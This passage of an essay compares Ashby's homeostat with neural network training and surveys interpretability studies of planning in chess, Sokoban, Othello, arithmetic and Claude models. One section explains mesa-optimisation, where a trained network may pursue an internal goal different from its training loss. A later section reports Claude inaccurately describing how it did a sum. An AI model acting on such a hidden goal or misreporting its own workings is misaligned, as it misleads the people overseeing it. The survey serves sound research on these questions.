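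In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how well guessing a network's settings would work on tasks where guessing would take too long to try. They used a method from physics to estimate how many of the possible settings reach each level of accuracy. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and learned to classify 30, 300 or 600 images of handwritten digits or clothing. Gradient training generally did better than guessing on new images, but its advantage tended to shrink as the number of examples grew. Directed steps are therefore essential for finding a working setting in a reasonable time, but they may explain less of how well that setting does on new images, much of which may come from the network's design and the examples it has to fit.

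Random trials become practical again after gradient descent has done most of the training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, randomly changed the weights of large language models after their main training, kept the best versions and combined their answers by vote. This worked about as well as standard methods of further training, although in small models useful changes were too rare to find by chance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models with school mathematics problems, trying 300 random changes at several sizes and retesting the best 20 on fresh questions. It found real improvements in 12 of the models, and on average a fifth of the selected versions still did better in the retest.

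The gains in these experiments may not depend on changing the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) instead added random amounts to the model's output scores, which worked as well as changing the weights, or better, on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to selection, voting and variety in the answers. If they are right, the experiments provide little evidence about how common good settings are.

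### After the training stops

Most developers fix a model's weights when they release it. The outer search then stops, and the comparison with the homeostat no longer holds. A settled homeostat will start searching again if someone reverses a connection. A robot controlled by a network with fixed weights has no second loop to restart the search. If someone swapped its sensors, it might steer the wrong way indefinitely, as Ashby's automatic pilot did with its ailerons reversed.

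Further training is the obvious remedy, but it may make the network lose what it has already learned. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed, much as the homeostat loses its old adaptations.

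A network with two inputs shows how this happens. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Task A is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and training brings both weights to 0.5. Task B is to output 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on B lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the output for A falls to 0.5. Setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would solve both tasks, but training on B does not raise w₂.

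Training a network on both tasks together would keep it from forgetting the first. Marek and colleagues did this without storing any old examples. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks. They mixed these into the training, and the forgetting disappeared. Ashby's experiment with two alternating environments worked on the same principle, but his machine had to find in a single jump a setting that suited both, whereas gradient descent can approach one gradually.

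The remedy works only while the network has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on English and Spanish text until it was nearly at capacity, and it then lost some of its English when trained further on Spanish. A model that had seen far less text improved its Spanish without this loss. They cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per weight, so six million weights can hold at least 12 million bits, compared with fewer than 19 bits for the homeostat's four uniselectors.

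Unlike the homeostat, a network may retain more of an old task than its answers show. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which some of what a language model seemed to have forgotten was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task.

Long training on changing tasks causes a separate problem, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new, whether or not it remembers the old tasks, as *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) explains. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is milder when the tasks change gradually.

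One remedy, continual backpropagation, adds some random change like the homeostat's to gradient descent. The version in *CBPNet* (2025) tracks how useful each unit has been and gives some of the least useful ones new random input weights. A reset unit is then exempt from further resets for a time, so that it has a chance to become useful. The homeostat needs a delay between uniselector moves for the same reason. But in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally did no better than the unmodified method on simulated robot-control tasks, which suggests that keeping old skills was harder there than learning new ones.

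By 2026 much of the research had moved outside the weights. Hou and colleagues survey systems that surround a fixed model with stored memories, reusable programs, and rules it must follow. One such system, Voyager, writes short programs as it explores its environment and stores them for later use. A new program leaves the old ones intact, so the library serves the same purpose as Ashby's wall of constancies. Some systems do change weights during use. In one method, the model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. This allows learning without a teacher, but if the most common answer is wrong, training will reinforce the mistake.

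Ashby let the observer decide which variables belong to the system. A model with fixed weights does not adapt in his sense, but that model and a growing library, treated as one system, might. Sometimes the system has to include people. Hou and colleagues mention files of rules for coding assistants, which developers revise as a project changes. Those developers have the same role as Ashby had when he trained the homeostat.

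### Recent work that uses Ashby's ideas

Few recent papers on trained networks that draw on ultrastability actually test it. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes the closest design, a memory network with two loops. The fast loop works within the current structure, and the slow loop changes that structure only when the fast loop fails. Unlike the homeostat, the network also merges parts that have become redundant.

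*Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) reports experiments on living nerve cells in a dish and on simulated networks. Both learned behaviour that stopped an unwelcome stimulus. When no behaviour could stop it, the connections that brought it in grew weaker. The paper likens this to ultrastability only in its discussion, so the link with Ashby is an analogy. Weakening these connections is also dangerous for an animal, as the case of the girl who could not feel pain showed.

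*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) tests keeping each unit's activity in a useful range during training, an idea taken from research on how brain cells adjust their own connections. This resembles Di Paolo's robots, but a unit can be moderately active while the network gives wrong answers, so training still needs the gradient to correct those errors.

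Two other papers are theoretical. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* presents ultrastability as a principle for designing AI agents. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) addresses when a system should change the limits themselves, which Ashby treated as the fixed standard of adaptation. During a fever, for example, the body maintains a higher temperature than usual.

### What a blind search can leave behind

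Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights using the same arithmetic for any task. The finished network can still be more intelligent than this process, because training only determines the weights, and what the network does afterwards depends on them. Training can produce an intelligent process if some setting of the weights would carry one out and the examples favour that setting. The homeostat fails the first condition because none of its settings would play chess, so searching through them could not produce a chess player.

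Conversely, an intelligent search can produce an unintelligent product. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the example of a bottle cap. It keeps water in a bottle well because a designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues used the example to separate a system selected by a search from a system that itself searches. They called the outer search the base optimiser, and they called a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well by some internal standard. Their other example was evolution, which gave plants heuristics that worked in the past and humans brains that can pursue goals in ways never tested during evolution. People can also choose not to have children, which runs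 against what evolution selected for.

A network's internal standard may differ from the loss it was trained on. If all the doors in a training maze were red, a network trained to reach doors might end up seeking red things. Similarly, the homeostat changes its setting when a magnet passes its limits, but staying within those limits does not become an aim inside the setting that survives.

Hubinger and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimiser" for a whole network whose calculation amounts to a search, and warned that it does not mean a little agent inside the network. The search would be an intelligent part in the sense that it chooses between options, but it might be spread across the network. They also held that one cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system searches, which is why later researchers have looked inside networks that play games and solve puzzles.

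### Learning within the prompt

Language models can pick up a new pattern from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this through a kind of gradient descent. If so, training by gradient descent has produced a network that runs a similar process on a smaller scale.

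Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the task is to find the output for 3. A learner could assume that the output is m times the input and start with m = 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope at m = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.2 raises m to 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the answer is 2 × 3 = 6.

A transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different places in the text, can get the same answer without calculating m. A simplified version multiplies each example's input by the new input, 3, and uses the result to weight that example's output. It then adds the weighted outputs and scales the sum by 0.2, giving 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. This arithmetic can be described as either a step of gradient descent or a weighted sum of remembered examples, so the right answer does not show that the model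 contains a learner.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a simplified transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if its training data meet a certain condition. It also found that, in general, the trained model does something other than plain gradient descent. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accepted that transformers can perform inner optimisation in controlled experiments, but called for better ways to distinguish it from other learning within the prompt.

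In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed more generally that a prompt affects part of a transformer exactly as a particular change in its weights would. For example, suppose a weight of 2 receives a signal of 3 without the prompt and 4.5 with it. The prompt raises the output from 6 to 9, as would keeping the signal at 3 and changing the weight to 3. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to more realistic transformers and checked it on simple regression tasks.

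The equivalence holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network with random weights, so it cannot by itself show that a model is learning. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of added weight changes can be written as gradient descent. They prove a match with ordinary gradient descent on the examples, but only in a simplified linear case. Their experiments with small transformers give some evidence of a wider resemblance.

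The weights correspond to Ashby's step-functions. They stay fixed while the network answers a prompt, so the network has a single field, and the prompt puts it in a different state within that field. An observer who saw the answers but not the prompt would think that a setting had changed.

Training conditions affect whether this ability appears. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) varied how stable a task was and how reliable the clues in the prompt were. When the task kept changing but the clues were reliable, the network learned to rely on the prompt. When the task was fully stable, the network generally stored the solution in its weights, but it still relied on the prompt if the clues were perfectly reliable. The homeostat could cope with two alternating environments only if one setting suited both, whereas training can find weights that let a network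 adjust to each environment it meets without further outer search.

Such an adjustment need not involve an inner search in the narrower sense of comparing possible actions. The weighted sum in the example produces 6 directly, without any comparison with 5 or 7.

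## Networks for chess, Sokoban, Othello and arithmetic: is there a planner inside?

A good move in chess often depends on what will happen several moves later. A network that finds such moves might run an inner search, comparing possible continuations before it answers. Or it might rely on a large collection of heuristics, narrow rules that each give the right answer in some situations. To find out which, researchers look inside the network, which is easier than looking inside a brain because they can read and change the activity of every unit.

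### Three tests of what a part does

A probe is a small calculation that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the position of a piece, from a network's internal activity. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activity contains information about that quantity. In a removal test, researchers switch off a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measure how much worse the network does. In a replacement test, which they call activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy a component's activity from one run into the other. If the output changes, the component carried information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output.

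Suppose three units each copy an input number x, and the network outputs the larger of the values in units 1 and 2. A probe can read x perfectly from unit 3, although the network never uses that unit. When x is 4, removing unit 1 leaves the output at 4 because unit 2 supplies the same number, so someone who removed the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Giving unit 1 the activity it has when x is 9 raises the output to 9, which reveals that unit 1 affects the output, but giving it the activity it has when x is 2 changes nothing.

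A probe therefore cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. A powerful probe may even compute the quantity itself from other information in the network's activity, so researchers compare it with a probe that reads the network's input or an untrained copy of the network. Removing a component can show that the network needs it, but not what for. Replacing a component's activity with its activity on another input can show what kind of information it carries if the two inputs differ in only one respect, but this can miss information spread across many components.

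Researchers can address the worry about probes most directly by editing the network's activity. If a probe links a pattern to a box going left later, they can add that pattern where it was absent and see whether the box goes left. But an edit can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so its effect means little without a comparison with random edits of the same size.

### A chess network that looks ahead

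Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program, which tries out moves and replies. The complete engine plans because people wrote the search program to do so. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Even without the search program, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

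Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so from 900,000 Lichess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to put the knight on g6. Researchers can check this because the network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares.

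For the replacement test, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's, to isolate whatever Leela has that the weaker network lacks. They then copied Leela's activity from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In a middle layer, doing this to the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 per cent only to 37 per cent.

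The removal tests traced how information travels between squares. The network has 360 attention heads, the components that move this information. One of them often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Removing this link, a single number among about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. If the third move was a rook move, the rook heads seemed to compute what the rook would do when it arrived. Blocking the information that the heads for the piece that made the third move carried away from that move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

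Finally, a probe predicted the third move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy. This result alone doesn't show that the network uses the information, but together with the other tests it is good evidence that information about a future move influences the network's choice of the present one.

Jenner and colleagues chose to test only hard positions that the network solves. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the square where the first move ended, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining positions. The researchers followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines.

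In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good lines. Replacing the activity on the first square of one line made the network more likely to choose the other line. Replacing the activity on that line's third-move square often did the same, so the later prospects of one line affect whether the network chooses the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh.

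Cruz could not say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Much of it depends on the type of position. The head that carries information back from the third move matters most when checkmate is near, and another head carries more of it when checkmate isn't near. A network that had learned enough patterns might behave in much the same way. But the same head seems to do the same job for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which looks more like a reusable procedure than a list of unrelated patterns.

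Cruz's probes also detected the opponent's replies, but replacing the activity on the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. Perhaps the network stores the replies without using them, or uses them indirectly in a way that replacement doesn't detect. Unit 3 in the example was in the same situation, but nobody has the wiring diagram for this network.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the network always acts on what its look-ahead finds. They read off the move the network would choose if all the layers after a given point did nothing. In one puzzle, the early layers gave greedy captures, a later layer gave a check, and only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. They selected puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had,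 and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on both sets, so the look-ahead had not failed. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. The late layers generally favour safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

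The training objective did not cause the forgetting. The network learns to predict how the search program will divide its search among the moves, and on the forgotten puzzles the program gives the winning move 93 per cent of its search on average. The network also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate is higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose. But the network evaluates one position at a time, so the estimate can help it choose a move only if something outside the network feeds in the position after each move, as the complete engine does.

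Planning in the network alone is therefore spread over many simple parts. Some matter far more than others, but none determines the move by itself. Look-ahead is one influence on the move, and a general preference for safety can outweigh it, whereas a little man who saw a forced checkmate would play it.

### Planning by local rules in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network for it in 2019. The network learns from rewards alone. In the usual version, it gains 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 0.1 for each step. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search program. Researchers call such a system model-free, yet this one often does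 better when it has extra time before its first step, as if it were using that time to think.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model-free agent plans. They defined planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. The prediction doesn't have to come from a separate model of the world.

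They trained probes to predict, for each square of the maze, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The network's internal activity has the same layout as the maze, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. A probe that used only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than a probe that used the visible contents of that square or the three-by-three patch around it. The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows on the maze, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before moving.

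To test whether the network follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They edited the network's activity by adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they edited the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases. A similar edit made the player push a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 28 per cent of cases for the player's route and 4 per cent for the box's. The probes had therefore identified patterns that the network uses.

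In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined another network of the same design one channel at a time. A channel is a grid with one number for each square. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers counted 59 channels, out of 96, that hold parts of the plan. Earlier probes had drawn on these channels but also on others that merely vary with them. When the researchers tried to make the network take a different step, editing the channels for the player's movement worked in 53 per cent of cases, and using a probe for that movement worked in 21 per cent. For the movement of boxes, the figures were 86 and 83 per cent.

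They confirmed the plan's importance with a removal test. At each step they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from its current input. Doing this to the 59 plan channels reduced the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of plan channels does not fully explain the difference.

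### How one plan forms

The network builds a plan by applying the same small sets of weights, called kernels, to every square and its immediate neighbours. Some kernels put the first marks near boxes and targets. Others extend a mark by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. A third group makes different directions on the same square suppress each other.

Take a simplified board with columns lettered from the left and rows numbered from the top. A box stands on B2 and its target is E5, three columns to the right and three rows down. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Each mark gives the direction in which the box should leave a square:

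| Update | Down first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Down on B2, right on D5 | Right on B2, down on E4 |
| 1 | Adds down on B3, right on C5 | Adds right on C2, down on E3 |
| 2 | Adds down on B4, right on B5 | Adds right on D2, down on E2 |

After two updates, both routes are complete. A push down from B4 takes the box to B5, which the marks spreading back from the target have reached. Together the marks describe a route across the whole board, although each kernel processes only a square and its neighbours.

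The box cannot leave B2 in two directions at once. Suppose "down" on B2 has a strength of 0.52 and "right" has 0.50. Each update adds half the difference between them to the stronger and subtracts the same amount from the weaker, so the difference doubles. After five updates "down" is at 0.83 and "right" at 0.19, and a sixth takes "right" below zero. The details differ in the real network, but a small advantage grows in the same way. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

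Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route just as positive ones do. On one large board, a chain of marks growing back from the target reached a fork, went up, turned and hit a wall. The negative numbers from the wall spread back towards the fork and weakened that branch. The other branch took over, and the chain reached the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

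The homeostat also drops a setting that leads to trouble, but only after its magnets have moved the wrong way. The network can reject a route before any box has moved, and because it keeps the rest of the chain, it doesn't have to start again from a random route.

The network usually takes the shortest route, although no part of it seems to measure length. Marks spread at a limited speed, so a short route normally connects first and then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by planting two half-finished routes in the network's activity, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to fill, the network took the long one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it took the short one.

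They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself searches. The evidence supports this if searching means developing several routes and keeping one. They also interpret the strength of the marks as a measure of value, a value that differs from the training reward because it doesn't penalise length. That interpretation is less secure because the same numbers also encode the plan and the positions of the walls.

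The Sokoban network is the clearest case of planning spread over many simple parts. It has an identifiable plan, and its kernels encode where a push will take a box, which is part of a model of the game. But no component evaluates the plan as a whole. Four other networks of the same design, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. In the main network, the mutual suppression between directions developed within the first 1 per cent of training.

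Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and turn to another, or why moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. The plan also fades over long distances. On zigzag mazes, the network failed when the board was more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve mazes up to 25 squares wide, which is further evidence that the researchers had identified the right mechanism.

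### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves could come next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that its training included neither the rules nor a board, but probes could read the contents of the board from its activity. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

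Those probes were powerful enough that they might have been computing the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity, could recover the board if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". These labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Edits based on the simpler probe also changed the network's predicted moves.

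A probe can score well even if the network doesn't keep track of flips, because the discs on many squares never change colour and remembering who placed each disc is enough to predict much of the board. According to figures in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe with no information about flips could score about 80 per cent for black, white and empty squares. The simple probe for those categories scored 74.5 per cent, so it gives no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. A more powerful probe scored 89 per cent, a little under half of the way from 80 to 100. The simple probe for mine, yours and empty scored 98.6 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the way from the corresponding no-flip score to 100. The evidence for an internal board is therefore strong, but only in the coding that Nanda found.

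Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that all of them learned similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier studies offered. The similarity makes it less likely that the internal board is an accident of one network's training, but only editing that board can show that a model uses it to choose moves.

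A network with an internal board could still be a collection of heuristics. It needs a way to update the board and a way to get from the board to the legal moves, and both could consist of narrow rules. One such rule might be that D1 is a legal move if A1 is mine and B1 and C1 are yours. A complete set would have one rule for each combination of empty square, direction and number of trapped discs, which makes 960 rules, leaving out the four central squares because they are occupied from the start. Applied together, these rules would find every legal move in every position, although each covers only one line of squares.

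*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for rule-following units by fitting decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the activity of individual units. It describes the network as first updating its internal model of the board and then using that model to predict legal moves. According to Nikankin and colleagues, who studied arithmetic, other researchers had concluded in 2024 that the network predicts legal moves with many heuristics. The two descriptions are compatible because heuristics can use a model of the board as input.

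OthelloGPT has an intelligent part in the sense that it contains a model of the board, and editing that model changes the network's predictions accordingly. None of this evidence points to planning. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so looking ahead would not have improved the predictions. A network trained to win at Othello might be quite different inside.

### Arithmetic by vote

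*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models it studied had neither memorised answers nor learned the method a child uses on paper. To subtract 68 from 226, the child works from the right, borrows where necessary and gets 158. The method works for numbers of any length.

They looked at four models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol. To find the components that matter, they first ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from a different sum, such as 21 + 17. A few attention heads brought the two numbers and the sign to the end of the prompt, and units in the second half of the network's layers then produced the answer. About 200 units in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to get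 most of its sums right.

The researchers then plotted each unit's activity for many pairs of numbers. One unit was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to narrow patterns such as whether the first number was even. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one such pattern.

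Suppose one unit gives a point to every answer from 150 to 180, a second gives a point to every answer from 130 to 160, and a third gives a point to every answer that ends in 8. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. The first two units need only a rough estimate of the difference, and the third needs only the last digits, so none of them calculates 158. If one of the range units fails, 158 ties with other numbers, but the vote still rules out nearly all wrong answers.

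Nikankin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed units. Removing all the units of one type reduced accuracy on the sums that type applies to by 29 per cent on average, from 95 per cent. Other units could often make up for the loss. When the researchers removed units of all the types that apply to a particular sum, the model usually got that sum wrong. Removing the same number of units of unrelated types did much less harm. With no units removed, the sums the model got wrong had more relevant units on average than the sums it got right, but those units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

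The researchers chose the patterns they looked for, so a more general method might underlie them. Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit is also a sensible way to subtract, and it could be called an algorithm that many units carry out at once. Unlike the written method, it does not guarantee that the votes will single out the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently, because the written method depends on separate digits.

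The arithmetic mechanism involves no planning. The units do not try out an answer and check it, or arrange steps in order. But a single subtraction hardly requires a plan, so we can infer little from this result about how the same models handle a problem with many steps.

The individual rules are about as narrow in the Sokoban network as in the arithmetic one. The Sokoban network is a planner because it applies its rules repeatedly to their own results. One update marks square B3 and the next extends the mark to B4, so a rule that reaches only one square can build a long route. Feeding the network the same opening view ten times before its first step raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The arithmetic network mostly adds up its units' contributions to a single answer, then produces it. The chess network is in between. It passes each position through its fifteen layers only once, which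 may be why its look-ahead fades at about the seventh move. A language model also has a fixed number of layers, but it can extend a calculation by writing down its working, because each line becomes part of its next input.

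## Language models: local mechanisms, shared representations and traits of the whole

A large language model uses the same weights to add numbers, write verse, translate and answer medical questions, so it might have a central part that identifies the task and directs the rest of the network. Such a part would be harder to find than the plan in the Sokoban network, because a language model is far larger and many of its units respond to several unrelated things.

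Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Because a single unit can have several meanings, they built a "replacement model" that swaps some of the network's components for more readable ones trained to approximate them, a method explained in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Haiku's replacement model has 30 million features, artificial units that are rarely active and often respond to one thing a person can name, such as Texas or sums that end in 5. The researchers traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, then checked the results by raising or lowering those features in the original model.

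In one of their simplest prompts, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin in parallel. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model produced "Sacramento".

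### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, the model finds the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. On one route, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, only 95 fits both features. The units that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 raised the scores of particular answers in a similar way.

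When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But it had used the same features as before, which do not follow that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from how it learns to do them. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about how its parts work.

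The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside written sums. The feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that an observation starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

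So a narrow part can serve many tasks. But something in the model must first recognise that a citation calls for addition and find the right numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how this happens for future work, and anyone who expects a more intelligent part could still look for it in that earlier step.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not start looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

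The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at various points in the text. This affected the last word only when done at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", and suppressing them led the model to write a line that ended in "habit", with different words before it. When the researchers planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

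This is a plan, although a small one. The model stores an end point and writes towards it, and it starts with more than one candidate. The experiments do not show that it compares the lines the candidates would lead to. In one case, the researchers planted "green" after a line ending in "light", and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense but does not rhyme, and nothing later in the process corrected it.

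Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model did not plan or their features did not capture the plan. Across all their work, the method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their successes show that particular mechanisms exist, but cannot rule out a central part at work in the prompts they could not explain.

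### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a language model uses across many tasks. They drew on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processors that mostly work separately. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace from which many processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues studied what information in such a workspace does, and took no position on whether a language model has experiences.

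Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words a model is ready to say, whether or not it is about to say them. It depends on the average

J = E[∂h′/∂h]

where h is the activity in one layer at one point in a text, and h′ is the activity in the last layer at that point or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying the model's current activity by J, and then by the weights that turn final activity into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words.

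Averaging across texts separates patterns of activity that generally make a word more likely from those that do so only in one text. Suppose slightly increasing one pattern raises the score for "spider" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in three texts. The average is 0.6, so the pattern counts as a representation of "spider". If another pattern raises the score by 0.9 in the first text but lowers it by 0.5 and 0.4 in the others, the average is zero and it does not count.

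In one test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" in several layers, although the model copied the sentence without mentioning fruit.

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers measured how strongly two word patterns were present, swapped the two strengths and left the rest of the activity alone. For one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

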